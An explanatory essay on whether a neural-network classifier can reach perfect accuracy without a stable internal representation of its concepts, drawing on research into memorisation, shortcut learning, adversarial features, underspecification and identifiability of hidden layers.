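# Can a neural network classify perfectly without a stable internal representation of what it classifies?

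## What do "perfect accuracy" and "internal semantic ground truth" mean?

A neural-network classifier is a program that takes an input, such as a photograph, and assigns it one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "dog". It learns to do this from examples that people have labeled, rather than by following a rule someone wrote. Training adjusts the numbers inside the network until its labels agree with theirs. Engineers then judge the network mostly by its accuracy, the share of inputs it labels correctly. Accuracy measures only the network's outputs. Whether anything inside the network represents the thing the label names, and does so consistently across inputs, is a separate question.

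A neural network can label everything correctly without having a single, stable internal state that represents what it labels. How far accuracy and internal representation can diverge depends on what counts as perfect accuracy and which internal property is missing.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe a case small enough to check by hand. Psychologists show infants and chimpanzees two pairs of objects and ask whether the pairs exhibit the same relation. The answer is yes if both pairs match, as with two diamonds beside two smiling faces, or if neither does. It is no if only one pair matches. If each object is a 0 or a 1, there are sixteen possible inputs. One circuit solves the task by checking whether each pair matches and comparing the results. Another has a component that computes the final answer directly from all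 four objects, and the output copies it. This circuit also checks whether the first pair matches, but that check doesn't affect the output.

Both circuits classify all sixteen inputs correctly, but only the one that checks each pair has a component for "the second pair matches". An observer could still work out whether the second pair matches from the other circuit, since its two components have the same value exactly when it does. For Geiger and colleagues, whether this means both circuits run the same algorithm depends on how complex a translation between them we allow.

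### From input to label

A picture enters a network as a list of numbers, one or more for each pixel. Each layer takes weighted sums of the numbers it receives, applies a simple non-linear function (such as replacing negative values with zero) and passes the results on. The layers between input and output are the hidden layers, and the pattern of activity an input produces in them is its hidden representation. Harding notes in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* that machine-learning researchers use "representation" for any intermediate activity, whether or not it stands for anything.

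The last layer computes a score $z_k$ for each label $k$, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p(k \mid x) = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Scores of 2, 1 and 0 for "three", "two" and "four" become probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%. Scores of 5, 1 and 0 give "three" a probability of about 98%. Both outputs count the same toward accuracy, which depends only on which label has the highest probability. The full list of probabilities, called the output distribution, contains more information.

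### Four strengths of perfect performance

In its weakest sense, "perfect accuracy" means labeling every training example correctly, which a lookup table can do. Labeling every item in a test set correctly is harder, because the network never saw those items in training. But a test set is a sample, usually from the same source as the training data, so a cue that happens to accompany the label in one will often accompany it in the other.

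A much stronger standard is a correct label on every possible input. The two circuits meet it because they have only sixteen possible inputs. There are about 10^1888 possible greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels with 256 shades. Nearly all of them are noise with no correct label, so the standard makes sense only after someone has decided which images count. No finite test can show that a network meets it for photographs.

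Under the strongest standard, the network must give every label the same probability as a reference, such as another network, on every input. This kind of agreement can be informative about internals. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of language-model theory, reports an "all-or-none" theorem for models that share an output distribution. Under specific conditions, certain simple geometric properties hold in all of these models or in none of them. The theorem doesn't cover networks that agree only on their top labels.

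### What "ground truth" normally means

In ordinary usage, ground truth lies outside the network. The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: humans at the heart of algorithms* defines it in its glossary as the known correct classification or output value, which may come from human labelling, sensors or simulation. "Internal semantic ground truth" is not an established technical term. The most natural reading is a fact about what an internal state stands for. Such a fact would make the statement "this activity means three" true or false, much as the contents of a photograph make its label true or false.

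There is no standard test for internal semantic ground truth, partly because researchers disagree about what a representation is. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), a group of philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, concede in *Use and usability* that there may be no single concept of representation they could all accept. It is more productive to split the phrase into properties that we can examine separately, most of which are easiest to picture geometrically.

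### Concept directions

If a hidden layer has two units, each picture can be plotted as a point (x, y), where x and y are the activities of the two units. Suppose two networks each give "three" the score 5x + y − 14.5, and answer "three" when the score is positive and "two" when it is negative. They place the same four pictures as follows.

| Picture | Position in network A | Score | Position in network B | Score |
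|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two dots | (2, 0) | −4.5 | (2, 0) | −4.5 |
| Three dots | (3, 0) | 0.5 | (3, 0) | 0.5 |
| Two fingers | (2, 4) | −0.5 | (2, 4) | −0.5 |
| Three fingers | (3, 4) | 4.5 | (2, 5) | 0.5 |

In network A, changing two to three moves the hidden activity to the right for both dots and fingers. This shared direction is called a concept direction. In *Do vision models know that three is three?*, Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026) define a concept as having a direction $v$ if $h(x') - h(x) = \alpha v$ for every pair of inputs $x$ and $x'$ that differ only in that concept. Here $h$ is the hidden activity, and only the length $\alpha$ varies from pair to pair. In network B, the same change moves the activity right for dots and up for fingers, so no common direction exists.

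Both networks label all four pictures correctly, but their probabilities differ here. Network A gives the picture of three fingers a 99% chance of being "three", while network B gives it only 62%. A straight line can separate twos from threes even if the concept has no direction of its own, so Sonthalia and colleagues treat these as separate properties.

The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that real networks resemble network A for the concepts people care about. It grew out of work on word vectors, where the step from "king" to "queen" was close to the step from "man" to "woman". In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted 612 papers using the term by December 2025, and they object to how loosely those papers use it. The strong version, that all the features a network uses are directions, is false because some language models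 arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak version, that some features are directions, is nearly impossible to refute because its defenders can always reply that a counterexample is not one of those features.

Lee and colleagues therefore want every claim to specify its model, layer, concept and data. A network trained on records of the board game Othello shows why the choice of concept matters. Researchers used simple decoders to identify the piece on a square from the network's hidden activity. The decoders were right only 62–75% of the time about whether the piece was black or white, but 99% of the time about whether it belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent.

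"Direction" is ambiguous because it can mean a step in the hidden space or the weights that read the number out. In network A, the step from two to three is (1, 0), while the readout weights are (5, 1). Yao, Li and Liu (2026) point out in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that these are different kinds of mathematical object. If we change the hidden space's coordinates with an invertible matrix $A$, a step $v$ becomes $Av$ but a readout $w$ becomes $A^{-\top}w$, so evidence about one is not automatically evidence about the other.

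A direction also doesn't have to coincide with any particular unit. Geiger and colleagues recount an experiment on a network that had learned to compare two pairs. The researchers could not match the steps of the pair-by-pair algorithm to groups of individual units, but they found those steps after rotating the axes of a hidden layer.

### Five properties, and the concept "three"

A concept is *readable* if a decoder, usually a small trained classifier called a probe, can recover its value from the hidden activity. Readability is always relative to a decoder, because the pixels of a picture already determine how many fingers it shows, and signals from the retina already contain the identity of an object. Baker and colleagues compare this to an encrypted file, which only someone with the key can read. Researchers therefore usually insist on a very simple decoder.

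"Three" does well by that standard. Sonthalia and colleagues gave 46 vision networks pictures of two and three in four forms: handwritten digits, raised fingers, dots and rendered spheres. Within each form, the step from two to three had a more consistent direction than chance in every network. In a vision transformer (a common type of image network) trained on labelled images, the average cosine between individual steps and their common direction ranged from 0.45 for digits to 0.59 for fingers, where 1 means perfect alignment. The signal is clear but noisy, and the pairs were approximate, since no two handwritten digits differ only in number.

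A network may not use a concept even if a probe can read it from the hidden activity. A representation is *used* if altering it changes the output in the way the concept implies. For example, moving the activity for two fingers along the two-to-three direction should change the label to "three". A classifier that only tells hands from dots might encode the number of fingers in its hidden layers without that number ever affecting the label, just as one of the two circuits checks its first pair to no effect. A probe cannot show whether a representation is used. That requires an intervention, which is a deliberate change to the hidden activity.

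Even if the network uses "three" in every form of picture, it may have a separate representation of "three" for each form. A concept is *unified* if the network reuses one representation of it wherever it occurs. The vision transformer did poorly on this. When Sonthalia and colleagues tried the direction from one form of picture on another, it did no better than chance in 8 of the 12 combinations. A later layer could still collect the separate signals and give the right label for all of them, as network B does with two signals.

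CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, failed in none of the 12. Passing the test required only beating chance, so this doesn't establish that CLIP has a single shared "three". Its cosines were 0.08 to 0.29 across forms and 0.51 to 0.74 within them, so its directions for different forms overlap only partly. These results are not yet a case of perfect accuracy without a unified concept, because the study examined general-purpose networks rather than classifiers trained to count.

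*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) discusses a better candidate for a unified concept: a direction in Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge across descriptions, languages and images. The model also uses this direction to produce its output. When researchers forced the direction's activity to ten times its normal maximum, the model generated text identifying itself as the bridge.

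A network may use the same representation for all pictures today and a different one later. A representation is *persistent* if it keeps its meaning as context, time or training changes. If further training rotates the hidden space of network A by a quarter turn and rotates the output weights with it, every score and probability stays the same. But the horizontal axis, which used to carry the number, now carries the difference between dots and fingers, and a probe fitted before the change would report the wrong concept. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) gives a general form of such transformations, which change a model's internal coordinates but not its output distribution. So even the strongest standard of perfect performance does not guarantee persistence. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes that directions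 can also drift with context, from one language to another.

A state could have all four properties and still only occur alongside threes without being about them. It is *about* three if it refers to that number of things in the world and can therefore be wrong. Suppose a hand with two raised fingers casts a shadow that looks like another finger, and the picture produces the state that pictures of three fingers normally produce. We are inclined to call that a mistake, but the state correlates perfectly with "three fingers, or two fingers and a misleading shadow", and under that description there is no error. Baker and colleagues make the same point about people who see faces in electrical outlets. Correlation alone cannot distinguish "face" from "face or outlet", so to call the response an error, we have to say what the state is for. Philosophers have rival theories of what determines that.

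Harding lists three criteria for representing a property: the activity carries information about it, the system uses that information, and the activity could at least in principle misrepresent it. The third is hard to test in a perfect classifier, which never gives a wrong label from which one might infer a misrepresentation. Geiger and colleagues introduce an error by setting a component's value directly. In the circuit that checks each pair, if the second pair is two smiling faces and the component for that pair is set to "different", the component's value is wrong for those faces and makes the output wrong.

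The difficulty takes another form when accuracy is imperfect. If the network sometimes treats a mismatched pair as a match, we can say either that it is running the simple algorithm and misrepresenting the pair, or that it is flawlessly running a more complicated algorithm with an exception built in. Geiger and colleagues acknowledge that calling the error a misrepresentation seems to depend on preferring the first description, even though the second fits the behaviour exactly.

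## Can a network score perfectly on a test without having learned the concept?

A lookup table is the simplest classifier that can score perfectly on a test without having learned the concept. Suppose a program stores 50,000 photographs, each with one of ten labels. Given a photograph, it searches for an exact match and returns the stored label, or a random label if there is no match. It scores 100% on the stored photographs and about 10% on new ones, and even a stored photograph with one altered pixel counts as new. Two pictures of cats share nothing inside the program until it returns their label, so it has no internal representation of "cat" for a probe to detect. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds conversations by looking up stored replies.

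A neural network can do the same job. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, proved that a network with one hidden layer can give any labels to any $n$ distinct inputs. If each input is a list of $d$ numbers, the network needs only $2n + d$ adjustable numbers. It first takes a weighted sum $a \cdot x$ of the input, with weights that give every training item a different value, so that the items line up in order. Each item then gets its own hidden unit, which switches on at a threshold $b_j$ just below that item:

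$$f(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{n} w_j \max(a \cdot x - b_j,\, 0)$$

Only the first unit is on at the first item, so $w_1$ alone sets the output there. The second weight then corrects the output at the second item without changing the output at the first, and each later weight does the same for its own item. If the items are at 1, 2 and 3, the thresholds are 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, and the desired outputs are 1, 0 and 1, then the weights are 2, −6 and 10. The same method works for any other desired outputs.

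### What happens when the labels are random

The proof shows that such a network exists, but not that ordinary training would produce one. Zhang and colleagues tested this with CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They replaced every training label with a random one and trained standard image networks with the usual settings. A small version of the Inception network reached 100% accuracy on the training images and 9.78% on the test images, where chance is 10%. With the true labels, it also reached 100% in training, but scored 85.75% on the test. On ImageNet, which has over a million training images in 1,000 categories, a larger Inception network fitted 95.20% of the random labels. The CIFAR-10 networks could also fit labels attached to pure noise.

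This undermined a common explanation of why networks do well on new data, which was that they are too constrained to fit just any data. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) gives the argument. Random labels contain nothing to learn, so test error has to be high. If the networks were constrained enough to keep training error close to test error, training error would also be high, but it was close to zero. Perfect training accuracy therefore does not show whether a network has found a pattern, or whether there was one to find.

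Networks trained on true labels do more than memorize, since no lookup table scores 85.75% on new photographs. Some networks memorize first and generalize much later, which researchers call grokking. A network that has memorized random labels isn't a pure lookup table either. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) describes networks trained first on random labels and then on new images with real labels. Training on random labels sometimes helped the second round of training, so the networks must have learned something about the images themselves. Under other conditions it hurt, because the later layers had become too specialized.

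### Shortcuts

A network that has only memorized its training images will fail a test on new ones, but a network that gets the right answers for the wrong reason may still pass. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on test data from the same source as the training data but fails on data that differ systematically. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with this arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when position no longer matched the label.

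A network could classify those training pictures correctly using any of at least three features: the object's shape, its position, or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Testing it on more pictures with the same arrangement would never show which one it had learned. Shape is the right answer only because the experimenters intended it to be, and nothing in the data indicates that they did.

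Geirhos and colleagues also describe a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan. Because pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than others, identifying the hospital was enough for a reasonably good score.

Researchers often call such behavior a Clever Hans effect. As *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts, Hans was a horse that seemed to understand human language but was reading the questioner's facial expressions, and he could not answer without seeing a face.

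The best-known machine example also involves horses, though people often misremember the flawed classifier as a neural network. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared a neural network with a classifier that used an older technique called Fisher vectors. Both were trained on the same 2007 image collection, and both scored well on horses. The researchers then divided each classifier's score for a label among the pixels of the image to show which parts of the picture produced it. The neural network's "horse" score came from the horse and rider. The Fisher vector classifier's score often came from a small source tag in the corner, which appeared on about a fifth of the horse pictures. Cutting out the tag weakened that classifier's "horse" decision, and pasting it onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the label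 from "car" to "horse". Removing the tag barely affected the neural network.

The tag can't explain the whole score, since most horse pictures lacked it. When the researchers grouped the pixel maps automatically, they found that the Fisher vector classifier also relied on horses with riders and on surroundings such as wooden hurdles. The maps show which pixels mattered rather than how the classifier represented them, but we would expect it to rely on several unrelated cues like these if it had no unified concept of a horse.

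The neural network also relied on a shortcut. The images needed padding to make them square, and in pictures of airplanes the padding was mostly plain blue, like the sky. The network used this blue padding as a sign of an airplane, and changing the padding method strongly affected its output.

### A shortcut in language

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, looked for shortcuts in models that judge whether one sentence implies another. For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge". A model could get this right just by checking that every important word in the second sentence also appears in the first. Where that rule applied in MNLI, the standard training set for the task, it was right 2,158 times and wrong 261 times.

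The researchers wrote a test called HANS, in which three such rules are right half the time. They ran it on several models, including BERT, then one of the best language models. BERT had scored 84% on MNLI, but on HANS, where chance is 50%, its accuracy depended almost entirely on whether the rules gave the right answer.

| Shortcut: a sentence implies... | Example where it fails | BERT when the shortcut works | BERT when it fails |
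|---|---|---|---|
| anything made from its words | "The doctor was paid by the actor", so "The doctor paid the actor" | 95% | 16% |
| any unbroken run of its words | "The doctor near the actor danced", so "The actor danced" | 99% | 4% |
| any complete clause or phrase in it | "If the artist slept, the actor ran", so "The artist slept" | 98% | 16% |

People also find the test harder than MNLI, but their errors follow a different pattern. Crowd workers averaged 76%, with nearly equal scores on the two kinds of item. Three linguists averaged 97%.

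BERT failed, but information about who did what to whom may still have been readable in its hidden layers without being used for this task. BERT did well on matching verbs to their subjects, which requires telling subjects from objects. McCoy and colleagues think that BERT most likely had this information, and that MNLI's examples had not made clear how it bears on implication.

After the researchers added 30,000 examples built like those in HANS to the training data, BERT scored 100% in all six conditions. To check whether it had only memorized the new sentence patterns, they repeated the training with some patterns left out. BERT's accuracy still rose from 22% to 98% on one omitted pattern, which included sentences such as "The tourists said that the lawyer saw the banker", but it stayed at 0% on misleading passive sentences. The extra training had given BERT a better rule for some constructions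 but not a general grasp of sentence structure.

### Equal scores, different rules

Some shortcuts come entirely from the training data. In one set of training images, doctors had drawn surgical ink around suspicious skin lesions, so the most accurate classifier for those images would have to use the ink. But often a good rule and a bad one score equally well on the data, and incidental details of training determine which one the network learns. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call this underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*.

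They illustrate it with a model of an epidemic. Early on, infections grow at a rate of $\beta - 1/D$, where $\beta$ is the transmission rate and $D$ is how long people stay infectious. A transmission rate of 0.5 per day with 5 days of infectiousness gives a growth rate of 0.3, and so does a rate of 0.4 with 10 days. The two versions fit the early data equally well, but infections peak at about 23% of the population in the first and 40% in the second.

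D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of the image network ResNet-50 on ImageNet, changing only the random seed, which sets things such as the starting weights. All scored close to 75.9% on the ordinary test, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's score on the ordinary test was a poor predictor of its score on the pixelated images. The copies also gave different labels to 16% of the ordinary test images on average, so they were computing different functions even on those images.

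Language models can differ much more. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained 100 copies of BERT on MNLI, varying only the order of the examples and the starting weights of the final classifier. Their MNLI scores ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%. On HANS items that test whether a model wrongly infers "The lawyer visited the doctor" from "The doctor visited the lawyer", their scores ranged from 0% to 66.2%. The copies seem to have learned different solutions. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), the copies that do better on such items and those that rely on word overlap lie in separate low-error regions of the space of possible weights.

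None of these networks was close to perfect on its original test, but an earlier experiment that McCoy and colleagues cite suggests that the spread would persist even as accuracy approached 100%. Fifty networks trained on an artificial symbol-replacement task all scored above 99% on the ordinary test, yet they ranged from nearly 0% to over 90% on one test with a different kind of input.

### Shortcuts in newer models

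These experiments are several years old, and BERT is tiny by current standards, but shortcuts persist, at least in models that combine images and text. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that such models often rely on an object's usual background instead of the object. It tests ways to remove this reliance from several open models, including Qwen3.5-9B. *GridVQA-X* (2026) describes models that answer questions about a picture from the wording alone, for instance by linking a noun or color directly to a likely answer.

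Making models larger does not seem to stop them from relying on shortcuts. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) bases the conclusion in its title on tests of 194 public models from 16 families. It also warns against assuming that models with better overall scores rely less on shortcuts.

Shortcuts are also hard to find. *SPELUNKA* (2026) points out that most detection methods look for groups of images on which a model does badly at a defined task. These methods would miss a shortcut that works on every available image, because there would be no such group.

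### False structures or real features?

Thesing, Antun and Hansen (2019), in *What do AI algorithms actually learn?*, make a much stronger claim: that current training methods force image classifiers to learn a "false structure" instead of the real one. They conjecture that the false structure matches the labels well, is simpler to learn and is unstable, so that tiny changes to an image can flip the answer. Suppose every training picture of a fire truck has a small blue line in the corner. "Contains a blue line" then fits the data as well as "contains a fire truck", and is easier to learn. Roughly, if $f$ is the intended labeling and $T$ the training set, a false structure is a rule $g$ with

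$$g(x) = f(x) \text{ for all } x \in T, \qquad g(x) \neq f(x) \text{ for some } x \notin T.$$

In their clearest experiment, a network had to classify a light stripe on a dark 32-by-32 image as horizontal or vertical. The researchers made the images with vertical stripes brighter by an amount too small to see. With black as 0 and white as 1, the pixels of a horizontal image added up to about 86 and those of a vertical one to about 106. After training on 60 images, the network scored 100% on 1,000 test images with nearly the same brightness difference. When the researchers swapped the brightness levels, it scored 0%, although the images looked the same to a person as before.

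Even here, it is hard to say exactly what the network learned. If it had only added up the pixels, it would have kept scoring 100% and 0% as the brightness difference shrank, but the scores changed to 98.5% and 0.6%.

A second experiment supports the claim about simplicity. A network had to learn a function that alternates between 0 and 1 across a range of numbers. When the input also contained a tiny extra number that revealed the answer, a network learned to use it from seven examples. Without the extra number, a network needed more than 5,000 examples to learn the real function, and 10,000 were enough.

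In both experiments the researchers planted a cue that predicted the label perfectly. The results show that a network can learn a false structure in training, but not that it always does. For ordinary photographs, Thesing and colleagues rely on adversarial examples, which are images with small, deliberate changes that make a network give the wrong label. Changing a single pixel is sometimes enough. They argue that a network that had learned what people see in an image would be harder to fool.

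*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) offers a different explanation. It defines a feature as any function $f$ that assigns a number $f(x)$ to an image $x$. With two classes labeled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if $y \cdot f(x)$ is positive on average. It is robust if that remains true after an adversary makes the worst allowed small change to each image. Ordinary training rewards usefulness but not robustness, so a network will pick up useful but fragile features that people don't notice.

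They tested this by training a network on images that seem to have the wrong labels. For example, they took a photograph of a dog and changed it imperceptibly until an existing network classified it as a cat. They then labeled it "cat", did the same for the rest of the training set with randomly chosen target classes, and trained a new network on the result. The labels would look random to a person, but the new network scored 63.3% on ordinary, correctly labeled CIFAR-10 test images, and 87.9% on a version of ImageNet with fewer classes. The networks that Zhang and colleagues trained on truly random labels had scored no better than chance. The invisible changes must therefore have contained patterns that distinguish cats from dogs in ordinary photographs.

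In a harder version, every image of one class got the same wrong label, so the visible features were consistently paired with the wrong answer. The new networks still scored 43.7% and 64.4%.

Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that this explanation doesn't cover every adversarial example. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates examples that exploit predictive features from "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots in a particular network's weights. People can also sometimes perceive the patterns. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) discusses experiments in which people guessed, well above chance, which labels a machine had given to adversarial images.

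Ilyas and colleagues better explain why fragile classifiers work so well on ordinary photographs. Many of the patterns these classifiers use are real, so "false" is a misleading word for them. But a real pattern can still be the wrong concept. If an invisible change makes a network call a dog a cat, the network was not detecting the property that people mean by "cat", however reliably the two occur together in photographs. Thesing and colleagues are right about this, and they also allow that the patterns may contain useful information that people miss.

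All of these networks make mistakes on some input with a clear correct answer, and for a false structure this is true by definition. Such mistakes can be hard to find. Lapuschkin and colleagues missed the airplane shortcut when they inspected the pixel maps by hand, and found it only with an automated search. A better test could in principle expose all these mistakes, but no test of labels could find one in the two circuits that compare pairs of objects, because both are right on all sixteen possible inputs.

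## Do identical outputs force identical internal representations?

Two networks can produce exactly the same numerical outputs on every input, not just the same labels, and still have different internal representations. Under certain conditions, though, identical outputs guarantee that their last hidden layers differ by at most a linear change of coordinates. This guarantee fails if the outputs are only nearly the same.

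### Rewriting a network without changing its outputs

The simplest network with a hidden layer has no non-linear steps. It multiplies the input $x$ by a matrix of weights $W_1$ to get the hidden activity $h$, then multiplies $h$ by a second matrix $W_2$ to get the output scores $y$:

$$h = W_1 x, \qquad y = W_2 h = W_2 W_1 x$$

Now take any invertible matrix $Q$, which is a transformation of the hidden space that another matrix, $Q^{-1}$, can undo. Replace $W_1$ by $QW_1$ and $W_2$ by $W_2Q^{-1}$. The hidden activity changes from $h$ to $Qh$, but the scores stay the same:

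$$(W_2 Q^{-1})(Q W_1)\,x = W_2 (Q^{-1} Q) W_1 x = W_2 W_1 x$$

Since there are infinitely many choices of $Q$, infinitely many networks produce these scores. $Q$ can rotate or stretch the hidden space, but it can't merge two points or split one point in two. Other changes to the network can merge or split points without changing the scores.

Suppose the only inputs are a canary, a robin, a salmon and a trout. Each is a list of four numbers, with a 1 in that animal's place and 0s elsewhere, so every pair of inputs is equally different. A network with four hidden units should give the birds a "bird" score of 1 and a "fish" score of 0, and the fish the reverse. We write $e_1$ for an activity of 1 in the first hidden unit and 0 in the others. Here are three networks that produce these scores.

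| | Network A | Network B | Network C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canary | $e_1$ | $e_1$ | $e_1 + 3e_3$ |
| Robin | $e_1$ | $e_2$ | $e_1$ |
| Salmon | $e_2$ | $e_3$ | $e_2 + 3e_3$ |
| Trout | $e_2$ | $e_4$ | $e_2$ |
| "Bird" score | unit 1 | unit 1 + unit 2 | unit 1 |
| "Fish" score | unit 2 | unit 3 + unit 4 | unit 2 |
| Cosine, canary and robin | 1 | 0 | 0.32 |
| Cosine, canary and salmon | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
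| Sum of squared weights | 6 | 8 | 24 |

In network C, the canary's hidden activity is (1, 0, 3, 0). The "bird" score reads the first unit and gets 1, the "fish" score reads the second and gets 0, and nothing reads the third. The other animals work out the same way. In all three networks,

$$W_2 W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

so the networks agree on every possible list of four numbers, not just on the four animals. They meet the strongest standard of perfect performance.

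Their hidden layers have little in common. In network A, the canary and the robin map to the same point, so no probe could tell them apart. In network B, the step from canary to salmon is perpendicular to the step from robin to trout, so there is no shared direction for changing a bird into a fish. In network C, the canary is much more like the salmon (a cosine of 9/10) than like the robin (1/√10), although the network never confuses birds with fish.

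### An elephant in the hidden layer

*Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) derives every set of weights that gives a two-layer linear network the lowest possible error on its training data. It divides these solutions into four classes, according to what else the weights minimize.

| Class | What it minimizes besides the error | Does the training data fix the similarity matrix? |
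|---|---|---|
| General | nothing | no |
| Least-squares | the size of $W_2W_1$ | no |
| Minimum representation-norm | the size of the hidden activity plus that of $W_2$ | yes |
| Minimum weight-norm | the size of $W_1$ plus that of $W_2$ | yes |

The similarity matrix shows how similar the hidden activity is for each pair of inputs. In the general and least-squares classes, it can take almost any form. Braun and colleagues demonstrated this with a task in which a network places items in a hierarchy. They chose weights that arranged the items' hidden activity in the shape of an elephant. The network still solved the task, but its similarity matrix reflected the elephant instead of the hierarchy.

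In each of the two minimum-norm classes, all networks have the same similarity matrix and differ only by a rotation or reflection of the hidden space. Braun and colleagues call such representations task-specific. The two classes coincide for the four animals, and Network A is nearly in them. Shrinking its hidden activity by 16% and enlarging its readout weights to compensate lowers the sum of squared weights from 6 to about 5.66, the lowest possible value. The only other networks that reach 5.66 are rotations and reflections of the rescaled network.

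### Why noise in the weights favors network A

Elephants are possible, then, but real networks often have hidden layers that reflect the task. Braun and colleagues asked what advantage this could bring.

Better performance on new data isn't the answer, at least in linear networks. The error on a second dataset depends only on the product $W_2W_1$, and networks A, B and C have the same product. The same goes for noise in the inputs. If we add random noise with variance $\sigma^2$ to each input number, the expected error rises by

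$$\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\lVert W_2 W_1 \rVert^2$$

where the double bars and the square mean the sum of the squared entries. That sum is 4 for the animals, so the error rises by $2\sigma^2$ in all three networks. No test with new or noisy inputs could tell them apart.

Noise in the weights can distinguish networks that give identical outputs, because it disturbs each layer separately. In network C, the weight from the third unit to the "fish" score is 0. If it drifts to 0.4, the canary's "fish" score becomes 3 × 0.4 = 1.2, which is more than its "bird" score of 1, and the network calls the canary a fish. In network A, the same drift has no effect because the third unit is never active. A drift of 0.4 in any other readout weight changes a score by at most 0.4, which is too little to change a label.

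In general, if we scale the noise to the size of each layer, the expected error for $P$ training inputs is

$$\frac{1}{2P}\left(\lVert W_1 X \rVert^2 + \lVert W_2 \rVert^2 + c\right)$$

where the columns of $X$ are the inputs and $c$ is the same for every solution. For the four animals, the first two terms add up to the sum of squared weights: 6, 8 and 24. So noise in the weights does the least damage to network A and the most to network C.

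Weight decay, a common training penalty, also favors A over B and B over C. It adds a multiple of the sum of squared weights to the training error. Network A's sum is small because both birds share one readout weight and the readout uses every active unit. B needs a separate readout weight for each animal, and most of C's sum comes from weights that produce activity the readout ignores.

These pressures favor the structure of the task, which may differ from the structure of the world. Network A no longer distinguishes canaries from robins because the labels don't require it to. If the labels had grouped canaries with salmon, the same pressures would have merged those two instead.

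Nobody has fully mapped the equivalent solutions for non-linear networks, but Braun and colleagues found similar freedom in a network with 1,024 hidden units that classified handwritten digits. They adjusted it until the hidden activity for 1,024 training images formed a picture of two elephants, while the predicted label for every training image stayed the same. This adjustment preserved only the labels, but they also made changes that preserve the outputs exactly, such as duplicating a unit and halving the outgoing weights of both copies, or adding units with no outgoing weights. Such changes alone produced a similarity matrix that no longer reflected the task.

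The modified networks did as well as the originals on test images when there was almost no noise. As noise in the weights increased, networks with rescaled, duplicated or idle units got worse faster than the originals. Duplication did less harm than the other two changes because the noise in the copies partly averaged out. This fits the linear theory. Ordinary training may also favor small weights without an explicit penalty, which could be one reason separately trained networks often resemble each other.

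### What exact probabilities reveal

The four-animal networks have only two labels. With more labels, the outputs contain more information about the hidden layer. Identifiability is the extent to which a network's outputs determine its representations. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) sets out the main identifiability result for networks that end in a softmax. Let $f(x)$ be the activity of the last hidden layer and $g(k)$ the list of readout weights for label $k$. The score for label $k$ is the dot product $f(x) \cdot g(k)$, which multiplies matching entries and adds the products.

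The proof starts by comparing each label with a reference label, which we can call 0. Softmax divides by the same sum for every label, so that sum cancels and only the difference between the two scores remains:

$$\log \frac{p(k \mid x)}{p(0 \mid x)} = f(x)\cdot\big(g(k) - g(0)\big)$$

If a second network, with $f'$ and $g'$, gives the same probabilities, the left-hand side is the same for both, so

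$$f(x)\cdot\big(g(k) - g(0)\big) = f'(x)\cdot\big(g'(k) - g'(0)\big)$$

Each label gives one such equation. Suppose the hidden layer has $M$ dimensions, and $M$ of the differences $g(k) - g(0)$ point in independent directions. If we make these differences the columns of a matrix $L$, and do the same with $L'$ for the second network, the equations become $L^\top f(x) = L'^\top f'(x)$. Since $L$ is invertible,

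$$f(x) = A f'(x), \qquad A = L^{-\top} L'^\top$$

The same $A$ works for every input. Each comparison of two labels determines the hidden activity's position along one direction, and $M$ independent directions determine it completely.

The proof also requires the hidden activity to vary in all $M$ dimensions, so that $A$ is invertible. Together, these requirements make up the diversity condition, which a network can meet only if it has more labels than hidden dimensions. Language models usually have enough labels. GPT-2 chooses among about 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), while its hidden layers have roughly a thousand dimensions. A classifier with ten labels can meet the condition only if its last hidden layer has nine dimensions or fewer.

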